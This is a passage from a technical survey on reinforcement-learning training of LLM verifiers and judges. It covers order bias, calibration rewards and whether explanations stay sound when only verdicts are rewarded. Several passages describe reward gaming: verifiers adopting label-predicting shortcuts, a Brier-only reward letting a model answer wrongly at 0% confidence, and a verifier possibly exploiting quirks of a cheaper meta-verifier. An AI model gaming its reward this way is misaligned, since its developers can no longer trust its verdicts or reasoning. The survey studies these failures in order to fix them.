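Even with balanced labels, a verifier may favour an answer because it comes first or second. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting point for the smaller *J1*, chose the better answer 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders for only 32.3% of pairs.

An exact-match reward does little to correct a strong order bias. A verifier that always answers A is right whenever the better answer comes first, so it earns 0.5 on average, the same as a verifier that guesses at random. Under GRPO, all of its judgments of a given pair in a given order earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the bias persists.

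Whitehouse and colleagues tried a consistency reward, which is 1 if the verifier is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. A verifier that always answers A then gets 0, while one that guesses at random averages 0.25. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch to compute the reward. The table compares three 8-billion-parameter versions of *J1* and the untrained model on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, a larger set of answer pairs with checkable labels. Each average is the mean of the accuracies in the two orders.

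| Training | PPE, right in both orders | PPE, average | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 54.4 | 32.3 | 54.9 |
| One random order per pair | 38.3 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 53.9 |
| Both orders | 39.1 | 58.8 | 42.0 | 57.3 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 58.5 |

The consistency reward raised the share of pairs that *J1* judged correctly in both orders by 4.8 and 3.4 points. Average accuracy barely changed, so the gain came mostly from more consistent verdicts.

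Xu, Zhou and colleagues changed the advantage instead of the reward. Their method, EIS-GRPO (Equivalent Initial State GRPO), samples 16 judgments for each order of a pair and treats the two orders as versions of the same case. Each judgment's advantage is the sum of two terms:

(reward − mean of all 32) / standard deviation of all 32
+ (reward − mean of the 16 in that order) / standard deviation of those 16.

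For a verifier that always answers A, the second term is zero in both orders. The first term is +1 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. In that second case, the verifier therefore gets a training signal against answering A, which ordinary GRPO would not give.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 pairs and compared EIS-GRPO with two simpler approaches, one that balanced the labels and one that included both orders as separate cases. They tested the judges on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs. In the table, "consistent" means the judge chose the same answer in both orders, whether or not that answer was right.

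| Training | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 37.7 | 68.6 | 49.1 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 41.3 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 42.0 | 78.0 | 51.7 | 77.7 |
| EIS-GRPO | 45.0 | 80.5 | 56.9 | 81.1 |

EIS-GRPO did best on every measure, but it needed large groups of judgments. With 16 judgments per pair instead of 32, it was right in both orders on only 40.9% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, slightly below ordinary GRPO with balanced labels and 32 judgments. It also needed both terms of the advantage, since a judge trained with only the first performed almost the same as before training.

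As with *J1*, most of the improvement was in consistency. A verdict that flips when the answers are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders, so average accuracy equals the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share that flips. By this calculation, EIS-GRPO raised average accuracy from about 53% to 55% on ReasoningJudgeBench and from 65% to 66% on JudgeBench. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders also rose, from 31% to 35% on ReasoningJudgeBench and from 20% to 24% on JudgeBench. Swapping the answers to find doubtful verdicts doesn't catch these errors, because the verdict stays the same.

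### Learning to score one answer from pairs

A verifier can also avoid order bias by scoring each answer separately. Scores for single answers are harder to collect than preferences, so Whitehouse and colleagues trained a single-answer version of *J1* on the same pairs. They split each pair into two inputs, and the verifier reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10. Both judgments earned a reward of 1 if the preferred answer got the higher score.

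This reward depends only on the ranking. Scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as scores of 3 and 2, so the reward doesn't teach the verifier what a 9 should mean. The verifier can also get no reward for a sensible score, such as a 7 for a good answer, if it overrates the other answer at 8.

At 8 billion parameters, the single-answer *J1* ranked 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs correctly, while the pairwise version with the consistency reward ranked 45.4% correctly in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the figures were 53.8% and 43.9%. However, the comparison favours the single-answer version, because a pairwise judge that guesses is right in both orders a quarter of the time, while random scores without ties rank half of the pairs correctly.

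A fairer comparison uses the pairwise judge's average accuracy and gives the single-answer judge half credit for ties, which is equivalent to breaking them at random. The single-answer version then scores 58.5% on PPE Correctness, compared with 58.3% for the pairwise version, and 61.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 58.5%. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise version is slightly ahead on both benchmarks, even without a consistency reward. Scoring answers separately removes order bias by design, but these results don't show that it makes a verifier better at telling good answers from bad.

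*IRPM* (2026) samples a group of critiques and scores for each answer in a pair, then rewards each score by comparing it with the other answer's scores. This makes a fair score less likely to lose its reward because of one bad score for the other answer.

Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, replace the 1-or-0 reward with a probability. Their verifier writes its thoughts about an answer, and the probability that it then says "Yes" to the question "Is this response good?" becomes the answer's score. If the average scores of the preferred and rejected answers are p⁺ and p⁻, the model's probability of the human preference is

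p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻).

Training raises the logarithm of this probability, which gives each pair a weight of p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻). A pair with p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2, while a wrongly ranked pair with p⁺ = 0.4 and p⁻ = 0.6 gets 0.6. Under GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward, by contrast, the verifier learns nothing from a pair it always ranks wrongly. Feng and colleagues report that their method beat 1-or-0 rewards across several benchmarks and model sizes.

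### Rewarding stated confidence

An exact-match reward gives the same score to a lucky guess as to a correct verdict backed by strong evidence, so it doesn't reward a verifier for reporting uncertainty. The probability that the model assigns to its verdict token isn't always a reliable measure of that uncertainty either. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that three sizes of Qwen3.5 tended to assign higher probabilities to wrong verdicts than to correct ones.

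A more direct approach is to have the model state a probability and reward it with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use it in a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). A model answers a question, states its confidence q and earns

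correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². The model therefore earns most by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of success.

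The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model can get the maximum reward by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models trained this way were almost perfectly calibrated but answered fewer than 2% of questions correctly. A logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with the correctness term, because it penalises doubt more heavily than the Brier score does. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, receives about −0.31 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, receives 0.

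Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, calibration error was 0.37 with a correctness-only reward and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis of uncertainty, its calibration error on the original task rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

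*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward formula by averaging over users with different risk tolerances. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

These experiments trained models to assess their own answers. The reward is simpler for a verifier, which assesses someone else's work. A yes-or-no verifier can give its verdict as the probability that the work is correct. Because the work is already fixed, the verifier can't choose an answer that is sure to be wrong, so the reward needs only a scoring rule and no separate correctness term.

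*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as a verifier that compares two solutions, explains its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10. A rating v is converted to the probability 0.1 + 0.08v. The reward is the logarithm of this probability if the solution is correct, and the logarithm of 1 minus it if the solution is incorrect. A rating of 10 therefore earns −0.11 for a correct solution and −2.30 for an incorrect one, while a 5 earns −0.69 either way. Because the converted probabilities range only from 10% to 90%, dividing a rating by 10 doesn't generally give the probability. For example, a solution with a 70% chance of being correct should get 7.5.

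Before training, the model rated nearly everything highly. Afterwards, its ratings separated correct from incorrect solutions much better and varied less. When Garg and colleagues added coding problems, the ratings bunched around 5. They took this to mean that the problems were too hard for the length limit, so they doubled the limit and removed the hardest problems. But 5 is the right rating when the verifier can't tell whether a solution is correct, so bunching isn't necessarily a fault in the reward. Because the main comparison was with the untrained model, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the scoring rule rather than from RL in general.

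GRPO's rescaling can also undermine a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of solutions of a certain kind are correct, and a verifier judges each one four times, giving probabilities of 60%, 60%, 80% and 80% that it is correct. Both estimates are 10 points off, so their average Brier scores are equal. But when a solution is correct, GRPO gives the 80% judgments an advantage of +1 and the 60% judgments −1, and when it is incorrect, the signs reverse. The average advantage is therefore +0.4 for 80% and −0.4 for 60%, which pushes the verifier towards overconfidence. The same happens with a logarithmic score. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) does this when training a generator with probabilities as rewards, so that each probability keeps its own scale.

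Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier also shows that calibration doesn't have to come from RL. Given a question such as whether a solution's final answer is correct, it outputs a probability and no explanation. They average the probability over both orders of the options, then correct it with a two-parameter formula fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions. On new solutions from the generator in training, the calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that was built on the same underlying model and used ordinary token probabilities. The verifier was still overconfident on problems that the generator mostly failed, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the solutions were correct.

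## What happens to explanations when only the verdict is rewarded?

A verdict-only reward depends on how often the verdict is right and on nothing else. Two verifiers that are right equally often earn the same average reward, even if one explains itself well and the other badly. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, express this as a formula. Let π(r, v | x) be the probability that the verifier writes explanation r and verdict v for input x, and let v* be the correct verdict. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward for that input is

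π(v* | x) = Σᵣ π(r, v* | x).

The sum runs over every explanation that could accompany the correct verdict. Shifting probability from a sound explanation to an unsound one does not change the sum as long as the verdict stays the same.

One of their examples asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a unit conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both prefer A, so they earn the same reward. The first points out the conversion error, but the second calls B's five minutes factually correct and prefers A largely for its presentation.

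Explanations can still affect the reward indirectly. If a verifier writes its explanation first and relies on it, careful checks may lead to the right verdict more often than careless ones, and training will then favour careful checks. But training favours whatever predicts the label, including shortcuts. Suppose careful checks lead to the right verdict 75% of the time, while preferring the more detailed answer works 78% of the time. The shortcut gets more reward on average, so training favours it. If both worked equally often, the reward would not help preserve the careful checks.

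### Guessing between two answers

As with filtered training examples, unsound reasoning is more likely to lead to the right verdict when there are few possible verdicts. A random guess between two answers is right half the time, but only one in a thousand is right when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American mathematics competition AIME.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues against verdict-only rewards by comparing verifiers with models trained on mathematics. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. They can't do this for a verifier that compares two responses, because it has to choose one of them. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument and adds that when a verdict is right by luck, the reward also reinforces its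 explanation, which can then affect the models that the verifier helps to train.

The first paper also measured how the two kinds of task differ, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, Gemini compared each model's solution with a reference solution, and correct answers with faulty reasoning were extremely rare. On HelpSteer3, a set of paired responses with written comments from human annotators, Gemini compared the arguments in each verifier's explanation with those in the comments. The explanations were flawed for 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model in RM-R1, a family of verifiers trained by RL on verdicts.

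The number of possible answers may not account for the whole contrast. People can prefer a response for many legitimate reasons, so an explanation of a preference can differ from the reference in more ways than a mathematical solution can. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also general-purpose models, so their results show that spurious correctness is common, but not that verdict-only training causes it.

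### Measuring spurious correctness

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose explanations fail to match a reference explanation. In its example, a user says they froze during a presentation. One reply comforts the user and offers advice, while the other lectures them about public-speaking anxiety. The verifier correctly prefers the first reply, but only because that reply has a bulleted list, whereas the reference explanation gives the reply's empathy as the reason.

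Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair in three benchmarks. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several human annotators. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference provide only labels, so Gemini received the correct verdict and justified it. Gemini then served as a meta-verifier, a model that judges a verifier's explanation. It picked out the decisive reasons in the reference and checked whether the verifier's explanation identified them. Explanations that gave a different reason failed, as did vague remarks such as "A is more detailed than B".

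Lai and colleagues also report the share of all judgments that are right in both respects, which equals

accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

Verifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely on these measures. On HelpSteer3, two 32-billion-parameter verifiers trained by RL on verdicts, RRM-32B and RM-R1-Qwen-32B, were 74.7% and 75.1% accurate, but their spurious correctness was 59.0% and 32.9%. We would expect such a gap if the reward leaves explanations undetermined, although the verifiers' training also differed in other ways.

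Guessing alone can't explain why so many of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with mismatched explanations. On RewardBench 2, it got 11.5% of verdicts wrong. If each of its judgments were either sound or a coin flip, it would have guessed right about as often as it guessed wrong, and lucky guesses would make up about 13% of its correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues found mismatched explanations for 36.7% of them. Many of the mismatched explanations must therefore have come with verdicts that were right more often than chance. The verifier may have used a shortcut that usually picks the better response, failed to state its real reason, or given a good reason that isn't in the reference.

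### Accuracy and explanations before and after training

Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with an exact-match reward to see what verdict-only training does. They used PPO, an RL method older than GRPO. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right in both respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
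| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

The 14-billion-parameter verifier became slightly more accurate on every benchmark, but the share of its judgments in which both the verdict and the explanation were right fell by 4.4 to 7.7 percentage points. Its explanations got worse even on pairs like those in its training data, which included the HelpSteer3 training set.

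The results for the smaller verifier are mixed. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 6.5 points. Correct verdicts with a matching explanation rose by 3.7 points and those without one by 2.8, so spurious correctness rose slightly as a percentage of correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3 the explanations improved a little while accuracy stayed the same. Lai and colleagues cite the PPE-Preference result as a case of accuracy improving at the expense of reasoning, but a drop of 0.6 points is weak evidence for that.

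After training, the spurious correctness of the two verifiers differed by only two or three points on each benchmark. The larger model had started with clearly better explanations and lost most of that lead. It may have dropped good explanations that weren't needed for a correct verdict, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a finer measure that gives partial credit. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate, specific points, about 4.4 per pair. The verifier lists its reasons, and another model matches them to the human points, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each of the verifier's reasons can match only one human point, so a broad remark can't count several times. The scores are added up and divided by the number of human points:

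agreement = total match score / number of human points.

They then trained a verifier using GRPO with a verdict-only reward. Its average agreement with the human reasons fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108, roughly equivalent to recovering 1.1 of the 4.4 points before training and 0.9 afterwards. They also tested it on 207 pairs of creative writing, a task type not in the training data, with comments from a different group of annotators. Agreement fell more on these pairs, from 0.2385 to 0.1677.

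These changes are modest, and the untrained model already missed most of the human reasons. Wang and colleagues trained a second verifier in the same way, except that its reward also depended on matching the human reasons. During training, both verifiers earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, but the second one's agreement on HelpSteer3 rose to 0.3718. RL therefore doesn't have to make explanations worse, and verifiers that earn nearly the same reward for their verdicts can give very different explanations.

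Wang and colleagues call a right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually refers to a model that pretends during training to share its developers' aims. "Spurious correctness" is a better name for what they measured, because their experiments don't test for hidden aims or pretence.

### What the weaker explanations look like

Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason that a verifier gave. One-sided praise, which means praising one response without comparing it with the other, changed the most, rising from 17.76% of reasons before training to 61.97% after verdict-only training. Reasons that were only about style and claims that a reader couldn't check against the responses also became more common.

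Verdict-only training also made the evidence less specific. Before training, most reasons cited a particular detail, such as where an error occurs. Afterwards, more of them made claims such as "the code has a logical error" without locating the problem, or generic remarks that one response is more detailed.

A comparison of two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, shows that a model can reach the right verdict without making the necessary check. The task was to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human annotators preferred Response B, partly because Response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Both models chose B, but only o3 noticed these two faults. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which stated that the ads were under 100 characters, and criticised A for not mentioning the limit. o3 matched three of the annotators' four points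 and o3-mini matched none. The example doesn't show what caused the problem, because the two models weren't trained as a controlled comparison of rewards.

Wang and colleagues infer from the rise in one-sided praise that the trained verifier often picks the winner first and then praises it. The explanations alone can't establish that order, because a verifier could compare the responses properly in its reasoning and then mention only the winner's strengths in its explanation. In that case the verdict might have a sound basis, but the reader still wouldn't see the comparison.

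*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a similar difference in language between a verifier trained with a verdict-only reward and one also rewarded for matching human critiques. On HelpSteer3, the verdict-only verifier's explanations contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for the other verifier. The verdict-only verifier used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while the other used "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often. The paper doesn't give the vocabulary before training, so the difference may have arisen because the extra reward widened the second verifier's vocabulary, not because the verdict-only reward narrowed the first's.

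### Matching the human list of faults

Some of the fall in agreement could come from a change of style. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors when it split the HelpSteer3 comments into points. A verifier that switches from criticising the loser to praising the winner may therefore match fewer points, even if its praise is accurate.

One example from Wang and colleagues suggests that this happens. The two responses describe a video game character's moves, and the worse one leaves out a section called "Unique Abilities". Before training, the verifier's explanation mentioned this section and received credit. After verdict-only training, its explanation praised the better response for including all the required sections. This refers to the same difference, but the matching model gave it no credit.

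In another example, about a programming tool, the human annotators said that Response A recommends the wrong command-line option. Both the verdict-only verifier and the untrained verifier judged that option correct, although Wang and colleagues present the verdict-only verifier's error as a sign of decline. The untrained verifier scored higher because it flagged a problem with the option in Response B.

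A change of style probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The creative-writing annotations list strengths as well as weaknesses, so accurate praise could earn credit there, yet agreement fell more on that set than on HelpSteer3. The vague reasons are also less useful to readers, whatever their effect on the score.

The choice of matching model seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues found that scores from DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker Qwen model were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). They also inspected 93 of the human checklists and judged them faithful to the original comments. These checks support the matching procedure, but they can't show that the annotators listed every good reason.

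### Can Gemini 3 Pro grade against its own references?

In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, decided which explanations matched them and was also one of the models tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks: 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. These figures are probably too low, because references that a model writes are likely to reflect its own way of judging.

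The references for PPE-Preference may also be unreliable. When Gemini 3 Pro judged these pairs without seeing the labels, it agreed with only 62.7% of the labels, fewer than the untrained Qwen3-14B did, so for more than a third of the pairs it had to justify a verdict it hadn't reached itself. Its reason may have been plausible but unrelated to why the human annotator preferred that response. A verifier with a different but better reason would then count as spuriously correct.

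Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's grading on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs for which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict. People decided whether each explanation was consistent with the reference, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of Gemini's positive decisions that were right with the share of actual positives that it found.) This suggests that Gemini can compare two texts, but it doesn't test the references, because people also compared the explanations with the references instead of judging them independently.

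The check in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* comes closer to testing whether a mismatch means a bad explanation. Researchers labelled 49 explanations by whether they correctly identified problems in the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparison of the main arguments with the human comments gave the same result in 45 cases (92%). With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. If it is near 81%, the errors could shift figures such as 26.10% considerably.

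The same grader and references apply before and after training, so a constant bias would largely cancel out in the comparison. This makes the rise in the 14-billion-parameter verifier's spurious correctness more trustworthy than any single percentage. The comparison would still be biased if training changed the style of the explanations in a way that made the grader harsher.

### When a sound explanation differs from the reference

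All of these measurements penalize explanations that differ from the reference. Sun and colleagues object that a valid explanation may differ from the reference, and that one resembling it can rely on unsupported claims. One person might prefer a response because it is accurate, and another because it answers the whole question. Neither explanation is wrong if both descriptions are true and both differences matter.

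Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that strong models rarely depart from the references. GPT-5 in its thinking mode had a spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3, 3.4% on RewardBench 2 and 6.9% on PPE-Preference. They argue that these models would disagree with the references more often if many different reasons were equally good. They conclude that the reasons behind good preference data are objective enough for the comparison to work.

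The reply is partly convincing because GPT-5 comes from a different company and wouldn't simply repeat Gemini's preferences. It shows that a capable model can usually find the expected reason, but not that a weaker model's different reason is wrong. Strong models may also share habits of judgment that people don't have. In the study by Wang and colleagues, which took its reasons from human comments, even the best models recovered only about 40% of them. This doesn't contradict the GPT-5 result, because the study used a stricter measure that counts all the listed points instead of only the decisive ones.

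Sun and colleagues also report a possible counterexample to the decline. They trained a verifier with SFT and then DPO, and scored its explanations against the same human checklists from HelpSteer3, also taking the order of the reasons into account. The score rose from 0.2059 to 0.2212 without any training pairs that contrast better and worse explanations for the same verdict. Adding such pairs raised it to 0.2624.

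However, this training may not have depended on verdicts alone. The general procedure ranks judgments by verdict first and explanation quality second, so the remaining examples may still have favoured better explanations. Some of the judgments also came from GPT-4o, which could have taught the verifier to explain itself better. The result leaves open whether explanations decline under any training based on verdicts or mainly under RL, which repeatedly reinforces the verifier's own judgments that reach the right verdict by luck.

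## Can an explanation be scored against a reference explanation?

Verdict-only training can make explanations worse, so several groups have added a reward for agreeing with a reference explanation. The reference usually comes from comments that human annotators wrote when they compared two answers. The methods below use a language model to compare meanings, because counting shared words would miss agreement when two people describe the same fault differently. The methods differ in what the model compares and in how much credit a partial match earns.

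### Matching separate reasons

In RationaleRM, Wang and colleagues turned their measure of agreement with human reasons into a reward. As in their tests, a model matches the verifier's reasons one to one with separate points from the human comments.

The model gives a match a score of 1 if the verifier's reason makes the human's point in full, 0.25 if it only touches on the point, and 0 if it is too vague to locate the problem. The set of matches with the highest total score is the one that counts.

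The reward also depends on the order of the verifier's list, which should start with the most important reason. It uses average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

average precision = sum of the precisions at matched positions / number of human reasons.

The precision at a position is the share of the reasons up to that point that match a human one.

Take the advertising task from the previous section. The annotators made four points. Response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit of 100 characters, while Response B left out the idea of playing in advance. Suppose a verifier gives five reasons:

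| Position | Verifier's reason | Match? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A exceeds 100 characters | Yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | B's headings make it easier to read | No | |
| 3 | A never names the product | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | B doesn't mention playing in advance | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | B sounds more energetic | No | |

The three precisions add up to 2.42, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.60. The score would be 0.75 if the three matching reasons were at the top of the list and 0.36 if they were at the bottom.

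The fifth reason doesn't lower the score, because an unmatched reason only lowers the precision of matches below it. The human points also have no ranking, so a verifier gets the same score whether it lists the hashtags or the broken character limit first. Finally, the formula counts every matched reason as a full match, even one the matching model scored at 0.25.

### Checking for the deciding factors

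In R-Align, Lai and colleagues train verifiers with the same kind of check that they used to measure spurious correctness. A meta-verifier lists the factors in the reference explanation that decided the outcome, ignoring generic remarks. It then checks the verifier's explanation for those factors and outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect", with no partial credit.

If the character limit is the deciding factor in the reference, the list above should pass despite its two weak reasons. An explanation would fail if it only praised B's headings or if it cited a fault that doesn't exist. When there are several deciding factors, the meta-verifier has to judge whether leaving one out is serious enough to fail the explanation.

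Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to run on every explanation during training, so Lai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a cheaper meta-verifier. Its decisions matched Gemini's with F1 scores of 84% to 91% on the three benchmarks. The final test still used Gemini, so a verifier that learned to exploit some quirk of gpt-oss-120b would not automatically do well.

### Measuring the overlap of core arguments

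*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* presents a method called RM-NLHF, which compares only core arguments. A core argument is a reason strong enough to justify the verdict alone. A scoring model counts the core arguments in the reference and in the verifier's explanation, then counts the matches. A match has to make the same point about the same response. The overlap is an F1 score, which here equals

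2 × matches / (reference arguments + verifier's arguments).

Suppose the reference has three core arguments and the verifier gives four, two of which match. The overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. The explanation reward is 1 if the overlap is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so this explanation gets a reward of 1. With only one match, the overlap would be 0.29 and the reward would be 0.

If the reference identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the scoring model counts that error as the only reference argument. A verifier can therefore lose the reward for its explanation by adding arguments, even true ones. If it finds the fatal error and adds two other core arguments, its overlap is 2/4, which is exactly 0.5, and it earns nothing for the explanation. It would earn the reward if it left out one or both of the extra arguments.

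### A test on 49 explanations

RM-NLHF chose this score by testing several automatic scorers on the 49 labelled explanations also used to check Gemini 2.5 Pro. In direct judging, the scoring model saw the task, the two responses and the verifier's explanation, but no human comments. The other scorers measured overlap with the human comments, using either all arguments or only the core ones. The table shows how many of the 49 labels each scorer matched.

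| Scoring model | Direct judging | Overlap, all arguments | Overlap, core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 (73%) | 42 (86%) | 45 (92%) |
| gpt-5-mini | 24 (49%) | 38 (78%) | 42 (86%) |
| gpt-4o-mini | 13 (27%) | 37 (76%) | 36 (73%) |

With gpt-5-mini, accuracy was 0.49 for direct judging and 0.86 for core-argument overlap, probably because direct judging requires the model to find the faults in the responses itself, while scoring overlap only requires comparing two texts. The developers used gpt-5-mini for training because it cost $2 per million tokens, against $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

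The sample is very small, so gpt-5-mini's true accuracy, measured at 86%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Its lead over direct judging is 18 explanations, which is too large to attribute to chance. The evidence for using only core arguments is much weaker. The difference is four explanations for gpt-5-mini and three for Gemini, and gpt-4o-mini did slightly better with all arguments.

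The sample may also have been unbalanced. gpt-4o-mini's direct judgments matched only 27% of the labels, while a coin flip would match about half. It may have accepted nearly every explanation when the developers had rejected most of them. If so, a scorer that rejected every explanation would have matched about 36 of the 49 labels, and gpt-5-mini's 42 would be only a modest improvement on that.

### References written by a model

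Most preference data has no human comments. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set for RM-NLHF had comments. Lai and colleagues fill this gap in the training data by having Gemini 3 Pro justify the correct label, as they did in their tests.

The quality of such a reference depends on the label, because the prompt forbids Gemini from picking a winner itself. If Gemini finds no important difference, it has to justify the label with minor ones such as tone, brevity or formatting. When the label is mistaken or arbitrary, Gemini can therefore present a trivial difference as decisive, and training will then reward the verifier for naming that difference.

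A convincing explanation isn't good evidence that a verdict is right, because a model can evidently write a coherent defence of a wrong one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, used a model to check whether the judges' explanations implied their verdicts. When judges disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of their explanations still implied the judge's own verdict, and human readers found that the true share was higher.

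*RationalRewards* (2026) also generates explanations from known preferences, for a verifier that judges generated images. It filters the explanations for consistency and uses those that pass as training examples instead of as references for scoring. Such a filter can catch explanations that contradict the label, but it is less likely to catch those that support the label for the wrong reason.

### Predicting the explanation reward

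RM-NLHF instead deals with the shortage of human comments by training a second model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward that an explanation would have earned if those comments had been available. MetaRM starts from the same model as the verifier but outputs a single number. Its input is the user's request, both responses and the verifier's explanation.

MetaRM learns from the pairs that have human comments. For these, the reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct verdict whose explanation doesn't match, and more than 1 if the explanation also matches. On the other pairs, the explanation reward for a correct verdict is the amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1, so a prediction of 1.3 adds 0.3 and a prediction of 0.8 adds nothing.

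The verifier's explanations change during RL, so a predictor trained only at the start becomes less accurate. RM-NLHF avoids this by updating MetaRM at every step:

1. The verifier writes new judgments for a batch of pairs.
2. The scoring model compares the explanations with human comments where these exist.
3. MetaRM trains on the resulting rewards.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the explanations for the remaining pairs.
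5. The verifier trains on both sets of rewards.

The developers tested this by removing the human comments from half of HelpSteer3. The other half kept its comments in every run. The table shows the average verdict accuracy on seven benchmarks for two small starting models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward on pairs without comments | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
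| Verdict plus fixed MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict plus updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |

Updating MetaRM added 0.6 and 0.8 points over the fixed version. On in-distribution tests, training with the updated version worked about as well as using human comments for all pairs. Updating it too aggressively, with a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch, lowered the Qwen model's average to 54.1%.

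The gain of about two points over the first row probably overstates the benefit. The first row is for training on a mix of pairs with and without an explanation reward, which the developers found did worse than using a verdict-only reward on all pairs. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals. A developer who has comments for only part of the data therefore can't assume that rewarding explanations on that part will help.

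### Writing a checklist for each pair

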